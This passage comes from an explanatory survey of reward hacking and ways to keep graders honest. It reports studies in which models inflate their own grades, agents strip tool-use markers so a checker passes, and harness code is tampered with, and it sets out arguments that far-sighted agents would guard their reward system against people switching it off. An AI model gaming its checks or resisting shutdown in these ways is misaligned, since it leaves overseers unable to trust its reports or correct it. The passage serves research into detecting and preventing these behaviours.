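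*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Training then makes the model more confident in the answers it was already likely to give. Suppose it gives a wrong answer with probability 0.7 and the right one with probability 0.3. The rewards are −0.36 and −1.20, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. A round of training that meets its target exactly squares the odds between the two answers, which raises the probability of the wrong one to 84 per cent after one round and 97 per cent after two. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls this a self-confirming loop. A grader that shares its weights with the learner also shares its mistakes, and rewards tied to confidence reinforce the mistakes the model is most confident in, even if it makes no attempt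 to cheat.

### When the grade is the reward

Self-rewarding training uses grades to choose between answers to the same prompt, so a model gains nothing by adding two points to every grade. But if the grade itself is the reward, the model gains by inflating it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves this for a simple case. If rewards range from 0 to 1, honest work gets at most *r* per step, and the model can always give itself a 1, then doing so beats any honest action by at least 1 − *r*.

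The summarising experiment mentioned earlier was one of several in the paper. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on single-digit arithmetic, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared models rewarded according to their own grades with models that also graded themselves but were rewarded according to an outside measure of accuracy.

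Grade inflation here is the average grade minus the average accuracy. When the grade was the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. When the grade didn't affect the reward, inflation fell to about 0.55 for summaries and to around zero or below for the other two tasks. Decoupling the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate it, but left substantial ordinary overconfidence on summaries, the task with the least clear-cut answers. That condition didn't reward accurate grades. A proper scoring rule could, but it would need the outside measure to compare them with.

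Mistral-7B inflated its grades while still learning the task. It solved about 75 per cent of the arithmetic problems, so a developer could not conclude from steady accuracy that the grades were honest. Both models were small and could cheat only by writing down a high number. The researchers caution that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a reward for it, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

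### A grader that hunts for exploits

A separate grader can have the opposite incentive to the learner's. In Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, this grader is called the Auditor, and it trains against a language model called the Hacker. Both work on a reward model that stays frozen. The Hacker's reward for an answer is

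R + λ log A,

minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and λ sets how much evasion counts. If A is close to 1, the second term is close to zero. If A is 0.1, the logarithm is −2.3, so the Hacker does best with exploits that score highly and escape the Auditor.

The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity, not the text of the answer. It learns from labelled examples, which has much the same effect as rewarding it for each exploit it recognises and penalising it for each false alarm. The genuine examples are answers that people preferred, checked against a measure of the true result. The exploits have to come from the Hacker's answers, but some of those score highly because they are good. Beigi and colleagues therefore rank them by

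S = (1 − C) × G.

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C is based on the reward model's internal activity, and is higher the more the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same way the preferred answer does. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer resembles a real improvement and S is only 0.2. If C is 0.25, S is 1.5 and the answer goes into training as a likely exploit.

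The archive stores suspicious answers that the Auditor still takes for genuine, and drops them once the Auditor recognises them easily. Mixing these with new answers keeps the Auditor from forgetting older exploits. The two models also have to stay evenly matched, because the Hacker learns little if every attempt fails. So after a warm-up period, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker is fooling it.

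In the second stage, a new learner trains on the reward R × A^γ, where γ is usually 2. Among high-scoring answers, the average A was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring these averages gives 0.79 and 0.04, so a genuine answer keeps most of its reward and an exploit loses nearly all of it. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the third column, Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers instead of using the Auditor.

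| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary PPO | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Passes held-out coding tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did better than the alternatives without making the learner less capable, but the learner still gamed the coding tests almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning. An Auditor trained on flattery could recognise padded answers fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to or from coding exploits was only a little better than guessing. An archive of one kind of exploit may therefore give little protection against another.

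The Auditor stops learning before the second stage. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a model trained to evade it. Other methods keep updating the grader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes one called APO, in which the reward model and the language model take turns training against each other without new human labels at every step. The survey warns that such mutual adaptation can make shared errors permanent.

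The August 2026 essay that proposed a right of appeal similarly suggests a grader that would invent new tests as the learner changed and keep an archive of past exploits hidden from the learner. A learner would then need an exploit that no earlier version had used. The essay also identifies two dangers. The grader might become so adversarial that it fails good work over far-fetched readings of the task, which is one reason to let the learner appeal. The two might also converge on tests that look sensible and answers that pass them, while both neglect part of the task. Image generators trained against a detector of fakes avoid this because the detector is also trained on real photographs, but a grader often has no comparable supply of work known to be honest.

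### Agents that edit their own evaluation code

Some systems improve the software around a language model without changing the model. This software, called a harness, gives the model its tools, runs it, and often scores and records the results. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. The system tests each new version on a benchmark, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that a change was beneficial. It keeps an archive of working versions and usually picks those with higher scores as parents of the next, so selection plays the role that reward plays in reinforcement learning.

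After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent at the start. Much of this improvement appears to be real, because the best agent also solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks in a second benchmark that was not used to develop it, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent.

A smaller experiment in the same paper had a different outcome. The underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and even made up the output. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this and scored each version from 0 to 2 on three tasks. A version could earn up to 1 for avoiding fabricated tool use, and a task without any fabrication could earn more if the model used real tools throughout. The checker relied on markers that the harness added to genuine tool use.

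One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, which its instructions said not to change. The problem remained, but the checker could no longer detect a fabrication. Anyone choosing by score would have preferred this agent to the one that had made real progress. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents and found that this made such hacking less frequent, but the agents could still change the checker's inputs.

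Selection by score can also work against repairs. Suppose a fault in the evaluation code adds 10 points to an agent's true score of 40. A version that repairs the fault drops from 50 to 40 and will probably leave fewer descendants, while a version that adds another fault of the same size rises to 60. Developers could remove this disadvantage by rescoring every version with the repaired code, but the repair would still not raise the agent's score relative to the others. To favour repairs, they would have to reward them separately, and they would need a way other than the score to tell a repair from a new fault.

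Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for changes of this kind in the published records of five systems. They define harness tampering as any change that breaks an obligation such as measuring what the code claims to measure, recording results faithfully, or staying within permitted access, whether or not the change is deliberate or benefits the agent.

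To test possible auditors, they had a language model insert pairs of edits into real records. The two edits had the same apparent purpose and location, but only one was tampering. When asked about specific edits, Claude Opus 5 classified 90.4 per cent of them correctly. Finding the edits in a long list of changes was harder. GPT 5.6 Luna, the auditor they chose for the real records, found 74.9 per cent of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless counterparts. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7 per cent of the tampering but cost about thirty times as much.

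| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average number of findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some of the tampering found in the first ten iterations was still present in the best agent at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. In HyperAgents, 59 per cent of the findings concerned evaluation, while the largest group in ADAS concerned how the agent ran.

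These rates are uncertain because they depend on Luna's judgement. If Luna had a 6.3 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each edit in a harmless change of ten edits, it would report tampering in 48 per cent of such changes. The real false alarm rate may be lower, since Wang and colleagues designed the harmless edits in their test to resemble tampering. They also checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand. The comparison between systems is probably more reliable than the absolute rates, though systems that make larger changes give Luna more chances to make a mistake.

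### What counts as a better grader

All three arrangements need a way to measure whether the grader has improved, and that measure becomes a new target. If a model judges its own judgements, it can learn to write judgements that it rates highly. A grader that earns reward for every exploit it reports can gain by reporting exploits that don't exist. A single number can also be misleading. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B as an auditor, it found 83.4 per cent of the planted tampering, almost as much as the best auditor, but it also flagged 81.2 per cent of the harmless counterparts.

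Adding a penalty for false alarms requires someone to decide which alarms are false. Testing the grader on an archive of known exploits is safer, but a grader that recognises all of them may still miss others. A second grader could check the first, but the second would need checking too. The checks must eventually rest on something other than another model's grade, such as a program with a known correct answer, a real-world result or a person's judgement.

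The August 2026 essay gives a reason to expect the learner to win this contest eventually. The learner can make as many attempts as its developers have the computing power to run, and it learns something from every grade about what the grader rewards. The grader can generate endless examples, but it can't label the difficult ones correctly without information from people about the intended reward. More computing power therefore helps the learner find the grader's errors more than it helps the grader recognize them.

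Suppose a learner finds an exploit once in every 100,000 attempts. Over a million attempts, it will find the exploit about ten times, and each success makes the learner more likely to use it again. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen attempts at the start, they have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one example.

One reply is that checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, an assumption Leike and colleagues relied on when they proposed reward modelling. A single fact about the intended reward can also cover many cases. For example, a grader that has learned that programs must not alter their own tests doesn't need a separate label for each way of altering them. A grader that generalises this way may keep up with the learner despite having much less information.

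Beigi and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this reply. The reward model gave genuine answers and exploits almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor could separate them using the reward model's internal activity, so the model contained useful information that its score didn't reflect. Selecting likely exploits with the formula for S also worked about as well as selecting them with a direct measure of the true result. However, the genuine examples came from human preferences, and the tests covered known types of exploit.

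The essay accepts that the limit may be far away in practice. In the attack on Hugging Face, people already knew that breaking into another company's systems was wrong, and a language model would probably have said so if asked, but that knowledge never reached the grader. The essay expects adversarial graders to work for a while, then fail as learners become more capable.

### Fresh labels and random audits

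A small amount of outside information can stop a model from learning to fool its evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward based on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work, such as whether a solution was correct. Its accuracy improved at first. When the researchers continued training for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10 per cent of the prompts prevented the drop, as did giving it for only 1 per cent. Stopping training early also prevented the drop, but left the evaluator just as easy to fool.

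*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent. The model learned to raise its score by adding praise of its own prediction. Part of the reward then came from a program that checked the predictable parts of the response, and praise did not raise that program's score. Where no such program exists, the outside information has to come from people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites evidence that models often don't learn to judge themselves reliably without human preference data.

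Fresh labels are useful mainly because they cover the learner's current behaviour. In the example above, the exploit at first occurred once in 100,000 attempts, so people were unlikely to see it. If training makes it occur once in 100, a new sample of 1,000 attempts will contain about ten examples. People can then correct the grader if they recognise the exploit.

They may not be able to correct it if the learner's own answers limit what they can express. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones didn't. They then had GPT-4.1 rank the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 per cent. Human labellers showed a similar pattern. The labels recorded which answer was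 better but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality.

Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 to 100 per cent. In further tests, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a batch also amplified more harmful tendencies, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and self-preservation. This counts as tampering with feedback, although the model didn't need to know it was in training. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such models.

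Replacing the grader didn't solve the problem. Four independent reward models gave higher scores to answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar. But as the batches grew, the top-scoring answers contained the word more often, because the model's good answers usually contained it. Collecting new labels over five rounds eventually slowed the spread of the word, but the answers also improved more slowly. By then the best model used the word almost every time, so most new comparisons were between two answers that contained it and couldn't show whether it belonged there.

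Developers would therefore need some comparisons that the learner hasn't shaped, such as two equally good answers that differ only in the suspected habit. They would also need good answers without the habit, so the learner could improve without adopting it. Both require someone to suspect the habit first. Hahm and colleagues built a detector for this pattern, but it had a false positive rate of 56 per cent.

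In a random audit, the developers choose a small share of episodes by chance and examine them thoroughly, even if the learner reported nothing and the grader found nothing wrong. Because few episodes are audited, the penalty must be large to deter exploits. Suppose an exploit earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average and auditors examine 2 per cent of episodes. Even if they never miss an exploit, the penalty that replaces a discovered exploit's reward has to exceed 39 to make honest work pay better.

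Audits are more useful for measuring how often the grader fails. If perfect auditors examine 500 randomly chosen episodes and find no exploits, the developers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.6 per cent of all episodes contain one. If the auditors catch only three quarters of exploits, the limit rises to 0.8 per cent, assuming they are equally likely to catch every kind. An auditor that is a copy of the grader will miss whatever the grader has learned to overlook, however many episodes it examines, so people or programs that check the result directly must do some of the audits.

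## What no upkeep incentive can guarantee

An audit is useful only if the developers can trust the auditor. Other upkeep incentives also depend on something trustworthy, such as a channel that the learner can't alter or a period of training without exploits. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved that a designer must make some assumption of this kind.

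### When any reward might be corrupt

In their model, every state has a true reward, which is the intended one, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. Both lie between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. For example, a household robot might stand in the shower, short-circuit its reward sensor and observe the maximum reward. They measure an agent by its regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which rewards were corrupt.

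Under the theorem's assumption that every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that produces the same observations. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. In one world, the true reward is 0 for the shower and 0.8 for the cakes. In the mirror world, each true reward is 1 minus the original, so the shower is worth 1 and the cakes 0.2. If the robot spends a share *x* of its time in the shower and the rest baking, it loses 0.8*x* per step in the first world and 0.8(1 − *x*) in the mirror world. It minimizes its worst-case loss by dividing its time equally, which loses 0.4 per step in both worlds, half the maximum. More intelligence wouldn't help, because nothing the robot observes distinguishes the two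 worlds.

The same theorem applies if the designer adds an upkeep term, such as a bonus for staying out of the shower, because the task reward and the bonus together form another reward function. A bonus can help only if the designer assumes some limit on how it can go wrong, for instance that a protected computer always reports the bonus correctly.

Some natural assumptions are still too weak to rule out large losses. Everitt and colleagues next considered worlds in which only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible in these worlds, and so can an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. If at most two of 100 possibly corrupt states are corrupt, each agent can lose 0.99 reward per step in the long run. The second agent fails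 because it can't find out which states are corrupt, so the state that looks best to it may be one of them. An agent that is uncertain about its reward therefore also needs a way to check its evidence.

A quantilising agent reduces the loss by picking at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of going to the one with the highest. Suppose that one of 1,000 states is corrupt and the agent picks among those with an observed reward of at least 0.968. Under the plentiful-reward assumption there are about 32 of these, so the agent has about a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one. Its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. This bound assumes that corrupt states are rare, which may not hold if the agent can create more of them.

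### When one reward can stand in for another

Even an uncorrupted reward may differ from the intended one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimise one reward function in place of another. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if changing the policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other, and unhackable otherwise.

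They proved that when an agent can follow any policy, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. An invented example shows why this is so strict. Suppose an upkeep bonus has put three policies in the right order:

| Policy | Value under the intended reward | Value under the task reward plus bonus |
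|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 10 |
| Careless work | 6 | 4 |
| Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between honest work and tampering | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss ranks above careless work under the combined reward but below it under the intended reward. A learner that switched from careless work to the coin toss would gain reward while producing a worse result. To rule out every such case, careless work would have to be worth exactly 6 under the combined reward too. Ranking the three policies correctly is not enough, because a random mixture of honest work and tampering can have any value between theirs.

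The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but it assumes nothing about how the environment behaves. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the result, because those sets still contain policies that differ by arbitrarily small changes in probability.

For an upkeep term, this generalizes the shaping dilemma. If a bonus changes the ranking of policies, the combined reward is safe in this strict sense only if the bonus exactly cancels the errors in the task reward, so that the sum ranks every policy as the intended reward does.

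The result is less strict when the agent has only a finite number of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Rewarding it for the attic and bedroom alone is safe, because no choice that raises this reward makes the owner worse off. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning only the attic would earn more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Roughly, a reward can leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. This exception doesn't cover language models, because they sample words from probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts.

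A hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. The definition counts any disagreement between the two rewards, even over policies that a learner would almost certainly never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, and point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They suggest that future definitions account for how likely a learner is to find each policy.

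*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and co-authors. The definition applies only to reward functions that correlate with the true one, and such a function is hackable if its best policy does worse than a chosen reference policy. The paper proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable in this sense. An upkeep incentive could more realistically aim for this standard, which allows some disagreement with the true reward function as long as training doesn't leave people worse off than the reference policy would.

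### Getting feedback from elsewhere

Decoupled feedback offers a way around the corruption theorem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check the faulty shower sensor against. With decoupled feedback, it can learn about a state from somewhere else, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

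Everitt and colleagues proved that this can be enough. Suppose at most *q* states corrupt the feedback the agent receives there. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can ask about each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. With *q* = 2, five reports are enough, because at most two are wrong and the other three agree. The guarantee may take a very long time to apply. For 100 states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states, the proof's upper bound on that time is about 21 trillion steps.

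The proof also requires that the errors depend on where the agent is when it asks, which is plausible for a faulty sensor. If the person is mistaken about showers and gives the same answer everywhere, a majority vote confirms the mistake. Decoupled feedback therefore protects better against tampering than against errors in people's judgement.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a practical training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the learner's policy independently samples two actions, one that the learner takes and one, the query, that it only asks about. A supervisor scores the query, and training makes the queried action more or less likely according to that score. The action taken may tamper with the feedback during that step, but the score usually applies to a different action.

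Suppose a supervisor scores useful work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to any score the learner receives. An ordinary learner receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose a decoupled learner, which asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, takes each action half the time. Half of its scores include the extra 10, whichever action it asked about. Queries about work therefore average 1 + 5 = 6, and queries about tampering average 0 + 5 = 5. Work still scores 1 higher, so training makes it more likely.

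The same cancellation appears in the mathematics of policy-gradient training. If δ(s, k) is the honest score for query *k* and *c* is the amount added by tampering, the average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)].

The symbol ∇ is the direction of policy change that makes the queried action more likely. The last average is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so they can't all rise. The two averages in the last term can be taken separately only because the learner samples the action and the query independently.

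This guarantee assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only their own scores. In the example, if tampering added 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries would average 5 and work would average 1. But if the learner tampered on fewer than 10 per cent of steps, queries about tampering would average less than 1, and training would still favour work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can succeed when such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later research.

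### Decoupled approval in a simulated world

The method was tested in REALab, a three-dimensional simulation in which the distance between two blocks represents the score, so an agent can change its score by moving a block. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and collect a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode.

The table compares several learners. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

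| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards that bypassed the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
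| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The learner that bypassed the blocks had nothing to gain by moving them, so its 6 per cent rate roughly indicates how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. However, much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from optimising approval one step at a time, rather than from decoupling. Learners trained on approval without decoupling never sought out the blocks, but they tampered with them when they came across them on the way to the apples.

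The penalty for detected tampering was an upkeep incentive, and it failed. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary learner it had not seen before, it caught every tampering episode. Once the detector's output affected the reward, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval did better, although its supervisor did not try to recognise or punish tampering.

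The supervisor was a network that had learned from the true rewards, not a person. Uesato and colleagues averaged the results over only two runs, each with roughly 100 million steps of experience. The experiment therefore shows what decoupling can do with accurate and unlimited approval, which people can't provide.

### What decoupled approval costs

The method works with a discount factor of 0, so the learner considers only the approval for its next action. Any foresight has to come from the supervisor, who must judge the long-term consequences of an action that nobody has taken. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder than judging an action whose results people can see. The learner also can't use its own experience to discover a long strategy whose early steps look useless to the supervisor.

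*MONA* (2025) combines short-horizon optimisation with far-sighted approval for similar reasons. It treats the loss of such strategies partly as a benefit, since a learner has no reason to develop a plan that its overseer can't follow. The method makes multi-step hacks less likely but leaves single-step hacks, which *MONA* considers easier to address.

Decoupled approval stops rewarding tampering, but it doesn't by itself give the learner a reason to protect the feedback. A supervisor could approve of repairs. This would be safer than the repair bonus discussed earlier, because the bonus needed to make sabotage worthwhile grows without limit as γ approaches 0, so a learner that looks only one step ahead won't break something now to earn approval for repairing it later. But it will also ignore any fault that its supervisor doesn't recognise.

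### How much protection is enough

An agent that plans far ahead may instead protect its reward system too much. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) begins with an ambiguity in any reward. If people send a reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

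The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the argument, describes a hypothetical magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera shows this number to the agent as its reward. From past experience, the agent can't tell whether its reward matches the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can easily find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent sets out to make the camera see a 1 forever. More energy would always help it protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might interfere, so it would compete with people for energy.

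*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares such an agent to a bear that performs tricks for fish until it realises it can take the fish from its trainer's hands.

An invented example shows how much protection can be worth. An agent earns 1 per step for as long as its reward system survives, and nothing afterwards. If the risk of failure per step is *p*, its expected return is

V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

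The agent can reduce the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001.

| Discount factor | Return at a risk of 0.001 | Return at a risk of 0.0001 | Value of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 909.2 | About 409 |
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.99 | About 0.08 |

With a discount factor of 0.999, the protection is worth about 409 steps of reward. The agent would stop work for up to 298 steps to build it, even if the old risk remained while it was building. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would not stop for even one step.

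The calculation doesn't depend on the cause of the failure. If the 0.001 is the chance that people will switch off the reward system, keeping them away from it is worth the same 409 to the agent. An upkeep bonus for every intact step makes the problem worse because it gives the agent more to lose. A bonus of 9 per step, the minimum needed to deter tampering in the earlier example, would raise the value of the protection to about 4,090. The corrigibility proposals try to prevent this incentive to resist being switched off.

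Each further improvement adds less to this agent's return. Reducing the risk to 0.00001 would add only 81, and removing it completely would add another 10. The agent therefore stops improving its defences once further improvements would lose it more reward than they gain. Without discounting, the return is 1/*p*, and each tenfold reduction in risk adds ten times as much as the last.

Even a heavily discounting agent may have no reason to stop adding protection if doing so doesn't reduce its reward. Once the agent in the magic-box story has secured a 1 at every step, it has no other use for its spare energy, so any reduction in risk is worthwhile, however small. The argument still applies only to an agent that can gain enough power to defeat people's attempts to stop it. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions behind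 the paper's conclusion, which concerns advanced agents that plan over the long term in an unknown environment.

### Short horizons

The simplest reply is to build agents that don't look far ahead. The Conversation suggests that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation for long-term planning in environments that include people. But a short horizon makes an agent worse at long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003 per cent of its value, so the agent would hardly work towards it. With 0.999, it counts for about 90 per cent, but protecting the reward system becomes valuable too.

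Far-sighted approval can recover some of the lost ability, but only as far as the supervisor can foresee. How many steps ahead the agent looks also matters less than what it can do in one step. Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to learn from approval of high-level actions, each of which may trigger many smaller ones. If one action is an instruction to carry out a whole project, tampering could happen within that action, and even an agent with a discount factor of 0 might choose it. They give this as a reason to keep decoupling even when the learner looks only one step ahead.

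### Capped and easily satisfied rewards

A cap on the reward per step limits how much the agent can gain from an exploit, but doesn't remove its motive to protect the reward system. Both the magic box and the survival example already have a maximum of 1 per step. A cap on the total works better. Suppose the agent doesn't discount, but doesn't care about any reward beyond the first 100. Reducing the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 then raises its expected total from 95.2 to 99.5, a gain of 4.3 instead of 409. The agent still has some reason to guard its reward system until it has collected the 100. After that, it has no reason to guard the system or keep working, so the designer needs another way to keep it useful.

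*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to provide one. It assumes that flawed training may reward hacks whatever developers do, and aims to control which motive this produces. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would give the model a desire to score well on its current task. If training then rewards a hack, it should strengthen this fairly harmless desire instead of a more dangerous one, as a dam's spillway carries off excess water.

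When people later use the model, the developers promise it the maximum score as long as it behaves safely, whatever else it does. Its desire for a high score then doesn't affect its choices, which depend instead on its other motives, which the developers hope are good. In the survival example, this is like giving the agent its reward of 1 per step whether or not the system survives, so it gains nothing by protecting the system.

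Redwood Research compares the score in this proposal to the grade a student has really earned, which stays the same even if the teacher records it wrongly. A model that cared about its score in this sense would gain nothing by seizing or guarding the database that stores the number. The proposal also requires the model to believe the developers' promise, keep the same motives during use, and care only about its score on the current task.

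Redwood Research acknowledged several weaknesses in its proposal. The desire to score well might displace the good motives that should take over once the model has its guaranteed score. It might also encourage more hacking during training, or leave the model unwilling to try when effort won't affect its score. The promise of a guaranteed score wouldn't stop hacking that comes from habit rather than from wanting a high score, such as automatically ending a program early to avoid failing a test. When Redwood published the proposal, it was still running experiments and had no results to report.

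A guaranteed maximum score would also remove any upkeep incentive that works through the score, because the model could not raise its score by reporting a faulty grader. It might still report one because it wants to help, and the proposed instructions ask it to tell the developers if they fail to provide the promised score. The spillway therefore suits a model in use better than one in training, when developers may want to reward it for reporting faults.

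### Whether trained models plan for reward

Turner raises a more basic objection, that reward shapes a model's habits without becoming its goal. Redwood Research likewise expects naturally occurring reward hacking to consist mostly of reflexes with no coherent goal behind them. Both views weaken the prediction of unlimited protection, which depends on an agent that values future reward and plans to secure it. They are also a reason for caution about the spillway, because a single desire to score well might make a model better at scheming than separate habits would.

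The objection weakens the two theorems much less. The corruption theorem applies to any policy, whatever produced it, and the result of Skalse and colleagues assumes only that the search tends to move towards higher measured reward. Habits can also be enough to cause tampering. The approval-trained learners in REALab considered only their next action, but without decoupling they still moved the blocks when they came across them.

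The severity of such failures may depend on the system's capability and on whether people can still change its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes most of the reward hacking in earlier research as benign, and says that designers can typically fix it by modifying the objective. Its argument for catastrophe concerns sufficiently advanced systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. An upkeep incentive that led such a system to protect its reward function from people would help keep the objective fixed.
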